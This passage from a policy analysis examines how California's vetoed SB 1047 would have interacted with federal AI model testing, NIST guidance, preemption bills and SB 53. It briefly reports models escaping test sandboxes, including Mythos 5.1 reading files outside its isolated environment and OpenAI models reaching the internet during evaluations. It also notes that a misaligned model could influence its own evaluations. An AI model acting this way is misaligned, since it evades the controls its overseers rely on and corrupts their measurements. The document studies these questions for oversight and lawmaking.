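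| White House accord | The company | No reported terms | No reported terms |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Anthropic, narrowly |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Federal tests of 2024 | The government tests the model itself | The model; other terms unpublished | Terms unpublished |

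Only in the federal tests does the company not choose the examiner, although it still chooses whether to take part. In the other arrangements, an auditor or evaluator that wants to keep working with the company has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois ban on result-based fees does not remove this incentive, because a developer unhappy with one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year. A state could avoid the problem by assigning auditors itself, but none of these laws does so.

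The inside evaluators probably see more than an auditor would under either state's law. But their access depends on the company's agreement, while an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to the necessary documents.

Redaction matters most when the state wants to act on a report. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full audit on request. In Illinois, the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted version, and the law provides for the same redactions even on request. The Attorney General could presumably seek the missing passages in a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect that they contained grounds for one.

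## How the bill relied on federal guidance

SB 1047 left many technical questions open, such as which tests a developer should run and how an auditor should judge a safeguard. It referred companies and state officials to the US AISI and NIST on these questions. Other clauses covered conflicts between the bill's duties and a federal contract or federal law. The table lists these provisions from the bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

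| Provision | Whom it concerned | Link to federal bodies or law |
|---|---|---|
| Section 22603(i) | Developers | Consider applicable AISI and NIST guidance |
| Section 22604(b) | Operators of large computing clusters | Consider the same guidance |
| Government Code 11547.6(d) | Government Operations Agency | Take similar federal thresholds into account when updating the computing thresholds |
| Government Code 11547.6(e) and (f) | Government Operations Agency | Keep audit rules and state guidance consistent with AISI and NIST guidance |
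| Section 22603(j) | Developers with federal contracts | State duties give way where they strictly conflict with the contract |
| Section 22608 | Everyone with duties under the bill | State duties add to those under other law |
| Section 22609 | Everyone with duties under the bill | The bill does not apply where federal law preempts it |

### "Consider" and "be consistent with"

The duty to consider federal guidance would have required a developer to read and weigh the guidance, but not to follow it. Suppose the US AISI recommended testing models with their safeguards removed, and a developer chose another method that it expected to reveal more. The developer would probably have met the duty if it could show that it had weighed the recommendation.

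Developers also had to consider industry best practices and guidance from California's Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setting bodies. The bill did not rank these sources, so the federal guidance had no priority if the sources conflicted.

Because the bill required consistency with federal guidance, the Government Operations Agency could not have issued audit rules that contradicted that guidance, even for good reasons. The bill required consistency "at a minimum", which suggests the state could have asked for more than the federal bodies recommended. In the example above, state guidance could have told developers to test a model both with and without its safeguards, but could not have told them that testing without safeguards was unnecessary. On topics that federal guidance did not cover, California could presumably have written its own.

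The bill expressly called for "binding auditing requirements", so their consistency with federal guidance must have depended on what the guidance recommended, not on its legal force. A company could have objected that a mandatory state rule can never be consistent with a voluntary federal recommendation, but that argument would probably have failed. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore have shaped California rules that carried fines.

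The state's own guidance, due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, would have had a weaker effect because developers would only have had to consider it. The bill still allowed the guidance to include more specific "requirements" under the developers' duties.

Because the bill relied on federal work, California did not have to build all the technical expertise itself, and developers were less likely to face contradictory instructions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already argued in June 2024 that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that developers claimed to follow. But the arrangement depended on the federal bodies producing guidance detailed enough to use.

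### The federal draft on misuse risk

The most relevant federal document in August 2024 was NIST AI 800-1, the US AISI's draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. NIST had published the draft in July, and the comment period was due to end on 9 September, 11 days after the legislature passed SB 1047.

Werner (2024) explains in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* that the draft covered anticipating misuse, preventing model theft, measuring the risk and managing it before deployment. It encouraged organisations to report regularly on this work. It also suggested safeguards such as filtering dangerous material out of training data and limiting access to some of a model's abilities.

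Much of the draft resembles the duties in SB 1047. In its public comments, the think tank IAPS recommended reordering the draft's seven objectives to follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. That would have brought the draft even closer to the bill, which arranged its duties in roughly that order.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. NIST says the draft drew on comments from more than 70 experts and added an appendix on ways to evaluate models. Its practices were still voluntary. A March 2026 update to Werner's article describes the guide as an active project as of August 2025, and NIST has apparently not issued a final version. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the main federal guidance on its subject would probably still have been a draft when audits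 began in January 2026.

It is unclear whether draft guidance would have counted under the bill. Developers had to consider "applicable guidance", so a careful lawyer would have told them to read the draft. But the state's rules had to be consistent with guidance "issued by" the federal bodies, and California could have argued that a document still open for comment did not qualify. NIST had a finished guide, its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, but that covers AI of all kinds and is much less specific than the draft about catastrophic misuse.

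AI 800-1 also covers only some of the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. It addresses people who misuse a model, whereas the bill's definition of critical harm also included disasters that a model causes while acting with little human oversight. A developer who followed the federal draft closely would still have had little advice on preventing such disasters.

### After the institute changed

SB 1047 named the US AISI without adding "or its successor". If the bill had been law when the institute became CAISI in June 2025, a company might have argued that the reference was no longer valid. A court would probably have treated the renamed body as the same one, and the bill separately named NIST, which still houses CAISI.

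The change in mission would have mattered more. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. If federal guidance had concentrated on security, California would have had less help with models that evade their developers' control, and more freedom to write its own advice on the subject.

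The consistency clause was riskier for the state if the federal bodies issued guidance the state disliked. An administration opposed to state AI laws could have recommended brief, undemanding audits, and a company could then have challenged a stricter California rule as inconsistent. The state could have cited the phrase "at a minimum" in response, which was a good argument but perhaps not a decisive one. The statute's own duties would have stayed the same, since the clause applied only to the state's audit rules and guidance.

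Legislators could have reduced this risk by tying the state's rules to federal guidance as it stood on a fixed date. But in 2024 that would have meant relying on an early draft, and the rules would soon have become outdated.

By 2026, some of the most important federal work had also moved to bodies that SB 1047 did not name. Executive Order 14409 had the NSA decide which models have dangerous cyber abilities, based on a classified test that California developers could not have considered as guidance because they were not allowed to read it.

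### Federal tests as evidence of care

SB 1047 did not count participation in federal testing as compliance with any state duty. A developer that let the US AISI test its model would still have had to meet every duty in section 22603, including its own assessment of the model. Section 22608 made the bill's duties "cumulative" with duties under other law, so even a mandatory federal test would not have replaced them unless federal law preempted the bill.

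The tests could still have helped a company show that it had taken reasonable care, which depended partly on how rigorously it had evaluated the risks. Testing by government specialists would have been good evidence of rigour, especially if the company could show that it had acted on the findings. But the findings could have damaged the company's case if the testers found that the model was unusually good at attacking computer systems and the company released it unchanged.

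Voluntary testing might also have affected companies that did not take part. The bill would have required developers to consider industry best practices, so once most leading companies gave federal testers early access, a court might have asked why another had refused. Refusal would not have been illegal in itself, but the company would have needed a good explanation.

### OpenAI's request for an equivalence rule

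An equivalence rule lets a company meet a state duty by meeting a comparable federal one. SB 1047 had no such rule, and OpenAI asked California for a broad one while SB 53 was before the legislature. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, written to Newsom on 11 August 2025, Lehane (2025) proposed that the state treat a frontier developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI and had announced that it would sign the European code.

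Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that this would avoid duplicated and inconsistent requirements. He added that federal agencies could run tests that a state could not, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. In a post presenting the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

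Federal expertise is a good reason to use federal tests as evidence. The o1 test, for example, drew on NSA specialists whom California could not easily have replaced. But OpenAI was asking for much more. Under its proposal, a company would have qualified by entering into an agreement, regardless of what the tests found or how little access the company gave the testers.

The federal agreements also dealt with different matters from SB 53. The public does not learn from a test of a model's hacking skills how the company manages risk, and the test does not oblige the company to report incidents. The agreements' texts were secret, so California would have needed special access to check that they were equivalent. The European code was a better candidate because its text is public and linked to legal duties under the EU's AI Act. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the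 request a sophisticated attempt at "regulatory arbitrage", which means choosing the least demanding set of rules.

California adopted a far narrower rule that applies only to incident reports. SB 53, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, allows Cal OES to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated federal standards, and it breaks California law if it doesn't.

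This version is easier to defend because a state office compares the two sets of requirements and the company must meet the federal one in practice. It could also save engineers from preparing two reports on the same event during an emergency. The main drawback is that the federal rule need not require companies to report to California, so the state could lose direct notice of incidents at companies based there.

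Cal OES does not appear to have used its power to designate a federal rule, and by December 2026 it had no obvious rule to designate. No general federal rule required frontier developers to report such incidents, and a testing agreement with one company is not a law, regulation or guidance document.

OpenAI's position has also changed. By August 2026 it supported "compatible" state laws that could become the basis of a national framework, according to *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026). Compatible laws would reduce duplication without letting a company replace one state's requirements with a private agreement.

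### Conflicts with federal contracts

Section 22603(j) exempted products and services from a developer's main safety duties "to the extent" that those duties would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract. If the 2024 MOUs were contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to use this exception.

The bill did not define "contract". In ordinary law, a contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, which usually requires each side to give something and both to intend to be legally bound. The companies gave the US AISI access to models and received feedback, which was an exchange of sorts. But organisations often choose an MOU to avoid a binding deal. The texts are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies accepted any enforceable terms, for instance on confidentiality.

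The wording of SB 1047 suggests that an ordinary MOU would not have qualified for the federal exception. A clause about shifting liability covers "a contract or agreement", while the exception mentions only "a contract". Courts often presume that legislators who use different words mean different things. Courts would also have had to interpret the bill liberally to achieve its purposes, which would have favoured a narrow reading of the exception. Legislators more likely meant the exception for government purchases, such as a model that a company adapts for the Pentagon.

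Even if an MOU had qualified for the exception, the company would have gained little from it. An agreement to give testers access to a model does not prevent the company from writing a safety protocol or protecting the weights. A conflict might have arisen if the contract forbade the company to disclose classified test results that the state required it to describe. The company would then have been exempt from describing those results, but its other duties would have remained.

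The exception also did not extend to other uses of the model. If a developer sold the same model to a federal agency and to the public, SB 1047 would have applied in full to the public version.

### Why an agreement cannot preempt state law

Section 22609 provided that SB 1047 would not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This mostly restated existing law, since the US Constitution already places valid federal law above state law. Congress can displace state law by saying so in a statute, or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state regulation. Federal law also displaces a state law if nobody can obey both, or if the state law seriously obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Federal regulations can displace state law too, when Congress has given an agency the power to make them.

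A voluntary testing agreement could not have preempted SB 1047, because it binds only the parties, if it binds anyone, and NIST has no power to turn it into a rule for the industry. NIST's AI 800-1 guidance could not have preempted the bill either, because it is advice.

Some federal contracts override state law, but only because Congress has provided for it. In *Coventry Health Care of Missouri v. Nevils* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the terms of federal employees' health insurance contracts overrode a state rule because a federal statute gave them that effect. No comparable statute covers agreements to test AI models.

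### The December 2025 order

In late 2025, President Trump wanted Congress to use the annual defence bill to block state AI laws, but Republican leaders left the measure out. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

Trump then signed an executive order in December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, to list state laws it considered too burdensome. Under SB 1047, California would have had to keep its audit rules consistent with guidance from the department compiling that list.

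The order does not repeal any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. The administration must persuade a court that a law is invalid or Congress to override it. The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports. Because that law concerns discrimination, the case does not directly test frontier safety laws such as SB 53.

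### Preemption bills in Congress

The proposals of 2026 would have replaced state laws on frontier AI with federal duties. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on AI model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said that the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million.

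OpenAI proposed something similar that week. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, calls OpenAI's plan "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A year earlier, the company had asked California to accept voluntary federal agreements in place of state duties.

In a commentary, LawAI, a legal research group, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Later that month, the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill that would give CAISI a statutory basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). States could rely on CAISI's guidance with more confidence if an administration could not reshape the center by itself.

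Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised frontier bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo annual independent audits and report critical safety incidents. It would also let the commerce secretary temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

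The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the summary names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. State attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal duties. According to Trahan's office, the narrower preemption won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June draft.

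If SB 1047 had been in force, the FRONTIER Act would probably have displaced the bill's requirements for published protocols, audits and incident reports. It is less clear whether the act would have displaced the bill's shutdown requirement and release ban, because neither clearly falls within the three areas. A company could have argued that a state ban obstructed the federal system of emergency orders. California could have replied that the act makes those orders the only way for *federal* officials to restrict a model on these grounds, and does not mention the states. Any provisions that were not displaced would have stayed in force, because SB 1047 allowed courts to strike out one part without affecting the others.

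By September, senators were working on a different bill. Citing a Reuters report, Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. This combination of a duty of care and a power to stop a release is closer to SB 1047 than any law the states have enacted. But the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

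None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, so the state frontier laws remained in place. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

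## One model under both sets of expectations

The two models the federal institutes tested in 2024 were probably too small to come under SB 1047, so this example uses an invented model to show how the bill and a testing agreement might have worked together. Suppose Newsom signed the bill and it took effect in January 2025. A company with a federal testing agreement spends $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The federal testing body, then called CAISI, examines the model for three weeks, and the company releases it on 1 March 2026.

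At each step, the two arrangements can relate in one of four ways. They may duplicate work, or one may fill a gap in the other. They may be in tension, where the company can satisfy both but has a reason to do one less well. Or they may contradict each other, where the company cannot obey one without breaching the other.

### Which models were large enough

The hypothetical model exceeds both of the bill's thresholds. At the same price per operation, 10^26 operations would cost $75 million, so a model would need about 1.33 × 10^26 operations to cost more than $100 million. A second model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost $90 million, so the bill would not cover it, although CAISI could still test it.

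Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At that cost, SB 1047 would have exempted the model regardless of how many operations its training took. Amodei may not have used the bill's method, which priced computing at average cloud rates, and he gave no separate cost for the upgraded version that the institutes tested. But the cost would have to be at least two or three times higher before the bill could have covered the model.

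OpenAI has not published how much computing power or money went into o1, so outsiders cannot be sure whether the bill would have covered it. It would probably have been exempt too, since the bill's thresholds were above any model publicly known in 2024. The bill's separate test for fine-tuned models would have covered either model only if it was built from one that was already covered. Both companies also released their models before the bill could have taken effect. At first, then, there might have been no model that was both tested under the federal agreements and covered by the bill.

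### The routine steps

The table follows the invented model from training to its first incident. In this example, training began in June 2025 and CAISI had access to the model from 2 to 22 February 2026.

| Date | Event | Duty under SB 1047 | Known federal terms | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Training begins | Have a safety protocol, cybersecurity and a shutdown capability in place | None | The state fills a gap |
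| 2–22 February 2026 | CAISI tests the model | Assess the model and record the tests before release | Access for testing, and feedback to the company | Some duplicated work, and a gap that federal testers fill |
| 1 March | Public release | Withhold the model if its risk is unreasonable | None | The state fills a gap |
| 31 March | 30 days after release | Send the first signed statement by this date | None | The state fills a gap |
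| 5 April, 09:00 | Staff discover that someone has stolen the weights | Report by 09:00 on 8 April | None | The state fills a gap |

The work overlaps in February, when the company and CAISI may both run hacking challenges on the same model. The company's engineers have to support both sets of tests shortly before a launch.

A second set of measurements is still useful. In the system card (a safety report published at launch) for its February 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. The company did not think this had caused a significant problem, but it acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. Government testers who build their own software provide a check on that influence.

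Federal testers may also know more about the threat. Anthropic wrote that restricted access to information limited its understanding of who might build biological and similar weapons, and of which abilities would matter to them. SB 1047 would have required companies to assess those risks without giving them the missing information. Specialists from the security agencies could supply some of it, or at least design tests that reflect it.

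The incident report in the table is due on Wednesday morning, because 5 April 2026 is a Sunday and the bill counts weekend hours toward the deadline. The company may also choose to warn CAISI.

### Handing the model to the government

The company must assess the model and put safeguards in place before any use "not exclusively related to" training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. If giving the model to CAISI counted as some other use, the company would have to do both before 2 February. Its first signed statement would then be due on 4 March instead of 31 March.

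That reading would also disrupt the tests, because a company could hardly put appropriate safeguards in place before handing over a model to be tested without them.

The three-week test almost certainly qualifies for the exception under the ordinary meaning of its words. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is evaluation, and the California Legislature did not limit the exception to tests by a developer's own staff. Government testers working under confidential terms are also not the public.

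The word "exclusively" could cause trouble if officials did more than test the model. NIST's description of the agreements also covers "other research". Suppose an agency began using the model to search its own networks for flaws. The agency would have no duties under the bill, because those fall on nongovernmental organisations and individuals. But the company would have allowed a use beyond evaluation, more clearly so if the agency paid for it. The company could protect itself by limiting the government's access to testing. It is not known whether the real agreements contain such a limit.

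Executive Order 14409 would have created a clearer problem for a later release. The company could meet both sets of requirements, but it would have less time to do so. Trusted partners who receive a model early under the order put it to practical use, so the company would have to meet the state's assessment and safeguard duties before giving it to them. If the partners received the model on 1 August and the public on 1 September, the signed statement would be due on 31 August, before the public launch.

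A company's staff can bring the date forward in the same way by using the model themselves. Anthropic drew on internal pilot deployments when it assessed Opus 4.6. If the invented company's engineers start using their model for everyday work on 1 February, its statement is due on 3 March. The company could argue that a pilot is a form of evaluation, but that argument weakens as the engineers rely more on the model.

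### Testing one version and releasing another

Suppose CAISI receives a copy of the model without safeguards on 2 February, and the company keeps training it until the end of the month. The version the company releases on 1 March has new safeguards and is better at using software tools.

The federal results still help with part of the state's assessment, because the company's testing procedure has to cover the removal of safeguards. A test of the copy stripped of safeguards is direct evidence of what a user could do after bypassing them.

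The February result is weaker evidence on whether the company may release the finished model. CAISI has not examined the new safeguards, so it cannot know whether they reduce the risk to a reasonable level. It also has not tested the model's improved tool use. An early version of o1 similarly had trouble calling tools. A company that relied on a low score from February, knowing that the model had since improved, would struggle to show reasonable care.

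The company therefore has to fill this gap with its own tests. For Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training, some with safety training and some without, as well as the final release candidate. Different snapshots did best in different areas, so Anthropic's final capability assessment included scores from any of them. This guards against underestimating a model because of one weak version, though it may overstate what the released version can do.

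Federal testers can also test a model again after its launch. According to OpenAI, CAISI had early access in 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and later tried to break into the released system. If CAISI does the same with the hypothetical model in March, the company can use the findings in its next annual re-evaluation and, if they arrive in time, in the first signed statement.

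### Secret tests and replicable records

SB 1047's duty to keep replicable test records is hard to apply to tests the company has never seen, such as the UK AISI's private hacking challenges. The company can record its score but cannot describe the tasks.

The duty covers the specific tests "used in the assessment" that the company must carry out before release. If the company leaves CAISI's results out of that assessment, it has no duty to record how CAISI obtained them. If it includes them, the words "as and when reasonably possible" probably excuse it from recording information that the government withholds. Either way, the company can comply with state law without revealing secret test questions.

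A cautious lawyer might still advise the company to base its assessment only on tests it can document fully, which would leave out evidence from some of the best-informed testers. But omitting a worrying result would be risky, because the quality and rigour of the company's investigation are factors in deciding whether it took reasonable care. It is safer to base the assessment on the company's own tests and add a record of the federal ones, with the dates, the version tested, the scores and a contact at CAISI.

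Some federal tests are fairly easy to document. US AISI and UK AISI published the main settings for their test on the public Cybench challenges, including a 180-second limit on each typed command. US AISI also disclosed that it had fixed bugs in some challenges. With these details, an outsider could come close to repeating the test.

By 2026, however, testers could learn little about the strongest models from Cybench. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks within 30 attempts, about fourteen months after o1 had solved fewer than half within ten. Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. Testers need new, harder tasks, and they have good reason to keep them out of training data. The tests that are easiest to replicate are therefore often the least informative, a problem that has grown since California's legislators wrote the bill.

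Companies would have had trouble with the duty even without federal secrecy. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, analysed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and found that outsiders could not reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Simula noted that such practices were common in the industry.

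That finding does not prove that Anthropic would have broken SB 1047, because the bill required companies to keep records detailed enough to replicate their tests, not to publish them. A company could have kept a full description in its files, but someone would have had to write it, including for tests that engineers changed in the last days before a launch.

### Citing a federal test in a signed statement

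On 31 March, the chief technology officer signs the statement of compliance and wants to mention CAISI's work. The federal disclaimer that test results do not indicate whether a model is safe to release does not in itself prevent this, because it concerns how readers should interpret the results.

The officer needs to put CAISI's score for an early version of the model in the statement's description of testing. Listing CAISI among the third parties "relied upon to validate compliance" would be misleading, because its staff tested only the model.

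Timing could also be a problem. The two joint reports of 2024 appeared 13 and 28 days after the models' release, and on that timetable a report on the invented model would appear between 14 and 29 March. If it appeared on 29 March, the officer would have two days to compare the statement with it. The company would have received initial findings before launch, but the final report might correct them.

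If CAISI publishes nothing, the officer has to decide how much of a confidential finding to send to the Attorney General. Like incident reports, statements of compliance have no express exemption from California's public-records law, so the company could not be sure the finding would stay confidential. Federal officials might become less willing to share details with a company that passes them on.

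The officer could support the statement with other tests and leave CAISI's out. But the statement must also include an assessment of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, and the officer cannot honestly describe the danger as small after learning otherwise from CAISI. The officer could state the conclusion and omit the confidential details behind it, which would usually satisfy both sides.

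### When a finding becomes an incident

Suppose that on 20 February CAISI tells the company that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. This finding probably does not start the 72-hour clock, because it fits none of the bill's four types of incident. A model that hacks a practice network because testers told it to is doing what its users asked, and the test reveals a risk that already existed.

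The company still cannot ignore the finding, because it must decide whether releasing the model would be lawful. The state would learn of the finding later, if at all, from the signed statement.

A finding about safeguards is harder to classify. If CAISI discovers in February that a simple trick defeats all the company's filters, the company can repair them before releasing the model. If CAISI discovers the same trick in April, when the public is using the model, the weakness may count as a critical failure of the company's technical controls. The company could argue that the weakness had existed since launch and that discovering it did not increase the risk. That argument would be much weaker once other people began using the trick.

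Incidents can also happen during testing. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during cyber evaluations by outside organisations. In one case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the filters on hacking. In another, the testing company Irregular had meant to isolate the model from the internet. The Irregular case looks more like a failure of controls under SB 1047. The bill did not specify whose controls had to fail, so the developer could have had to report a tester's mistake.

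Not every escape would qualify. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment and read files outside it. The system card rates the event as low severity. A developer could reasonably conclude that such an event did not demonstrably increase the risk of a catastrophe, although the same behaviour might do so if the model had access to more important systems.

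The reporting period starts when the developer learns of an incident, even if the tester knew earlier. If CAISI sees the invented model escape on 10 February but tells the company only on 22 February, the report is due on 25 February. No published term of the federal agreements requires CAISI to tell the company sooner. The reporting duty also applies before release, so California might learn of this incident a few days before the launch.

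SB 1047's reporting requirement may also fail to cover a theft from the government. It requires developers to report incidents affecting the covered model or any derivatives, including exact copies, that are "controlled by the developer". If someone stole a copy from a government computer, the company might argue that it no longer controlled that copy and had nothing to report. A court could hold that the theft of identical weights also affects the original model, but this is uncertain. The uncertainty matters because California would most want to know about the theft of a copy without safeguards.

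Federal law has had similar problems of definition. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, the "critical" incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

### Where the rules could contradict each other

The clearest potential conflict would arise if the hypothetical model escaped from a classified test environment and a company employee with a security clearance learned of it. State law would give the company 72 hours to report the escape, while federal law would restrict what the employee could disclose.

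In most cases the company could probably comply with both. SB 1047 does not list what an incident report must contain, so the company could send a short notice that an incident had occurred and that the details were classified. If the incident's existence is classified, even this notice would be illegal, and the company could not comply with both. Valid federal law would then prevail. The company would still need to work this out within three days, perhaps with lawyers who are not cleared to know what happened.

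An agreement might forbid the company to reveal anything that happens during testing, even though nothing is classified. If the agreement is a contract, the bill's exception for strict conflicts with federal contracts might excuse the company from reporting. If it is a non-binding MOU, the company has to report and break its promise. It would face no legal penalty for breaking the promise, but CAISI might be less open with it in future.

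The parties could prevent this with one sentence allowing any disclosure that the law requires. Confidentiality agreements commonly include one, and the federal agreements may already have it.

### Anthropic's reports in 2026

Two of Anthropic's 2026 system cards together provide a partial check on the invented example. Opus 4.6 was released about a month after SB 53 took effect. Its *System Card* (2026) has a section on testing with CAISI among the biological evaluations and another on CAISI's assessment of the model's cyber abilities.

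SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, lets a developer use a larger document, such as a system card, to publish the required summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer can therefore describe a federal test once, in that document, and meet part of the state's requirement.

Anthropic's account of how it decided to release Opus 4.6 describes no conflict between federal testing and state law. Its internal teams tested the model and wrote a report, a separate team criticised that report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made the decision. Anthropic also gathered evidence from outside assessments during this process. Neither CAISI nor California had to approve the release.

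The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, deals with state law more directly. Anthropic says it meets its obligations through a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers both SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, outside evaluators test versions of a model with and without training to prevent harmful behaviour, and their input informs the decision to launch. The card's introduction presents this testing as part of the company's compliance work and mentions no conflict with any federal arrangement.

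This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about SB 1047. A company has little reason to describe its legal difficulties in a launch document, and Anthropic has argued that developers should publish system cards. More importantly, SB 53 omits several of the duties that caused trouble for the invented model, such as replicable test records and signed statements. Anthropic combined federal testing with a transparency law, but it did not have to meet the stricter duties that Newsom vetoed.

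## Whether voluntary testing could do without legal force

When SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the federal government test their models, though no law required it. If such agreements were enough, California's duties would have added costs without adding much safety. The companies, the bill's author and the governor all took positions on this in August and September 2024. The two years since provide some evidence on who was right.

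### What the companies and Wiener argued

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Wiener on 21 August 2024 to oppose the bill. He argued that the federal government should handle the most serious risks of frontier AI because they affect national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Eight days later, Altman welcomed the testing agreement in the post quoted by Nextgov/FCW, writing that testing should happen nationally and that the "US needs to continue to lead!"

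There are good practical reasons to test models nationally rather than state by state. The federal government has classified intelligence about weapons and attackers, and a single federal tester can compare the leading models using the same methods. Few states could hire the specialists to do that. But these reasons don't show that testing should be voluntary, since Congress could require companies to submit their models to a federal tester. SB 1047 would not have interfered with national testing either, because it set up no state tests.

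Wiener replied the same day. He agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the problem, but doubted that it would. He described the bill as asking large AI companies to test their models for catastrophic risks, which they had already committed to do. He pointed out that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a developer could not escape it by moving its headquarters.

A law that requires what a company already intends to do should cost it little, and it stops rivals from gaining an advantage by breaking the same promise. The 2023 White House commitments included testing, as Wiener said, but they did not include a shutdown capability, signed compliance statements, annual audits or a ban on unreasonably risky releases. OpenAI could therefore sincerely support testing and still consider the rest of the bill too costly.

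Anthropic took a position between the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of this. He saw value in making companies write safety plans and be honest about them, and in clarifying the standard of care, but he still found parts of the bill worrying or ambiguous. The amendments had often followed Anthropic's suggestions, so the company was partly judging its own work. It announced its federal testing agreement eight days after the letter, so it evidently did not think such an agreement made a law unnecessary.

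Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Newsom against the bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Two of the bill's opponents in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told the news site in 2026 that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still prefers federal regulation and wants an AI safety institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Such an institute would need legal powers, which the institute that signed the 2024 agreements lacked.

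### The governor's reliance on the institute

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), California Governor Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, but that it had to rest on evidence and science. He pointed to the US AISI, which was developing guidance on national security risks, and to the risk analyses that state agencies were carrying out under his September 2023 executive order.

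A state that legislates before anyone can measure a danger may well regulate the wrong thing. At the time of the veto in September 2024, a specialist federal body was about to publish its first measurements, and its report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared seven weeks later. If detailed guidance had followed and Congress had acted on it, California would have lost little by waiting.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance on misuse apparently never got past its second draft, and Congress had still passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. Newsom could not have known this when he vetoed SB 1047, but he could have seen the risk, because the executive branch had created the institute without a statute to protect it and a presidential election was five weeks away. He could have supported both the institute and a state law, since SB 1047 required developers to consider the institute's guidance.

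Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations", as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports. He also said that voluntary commitments from industry are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

### What a violation would have cost

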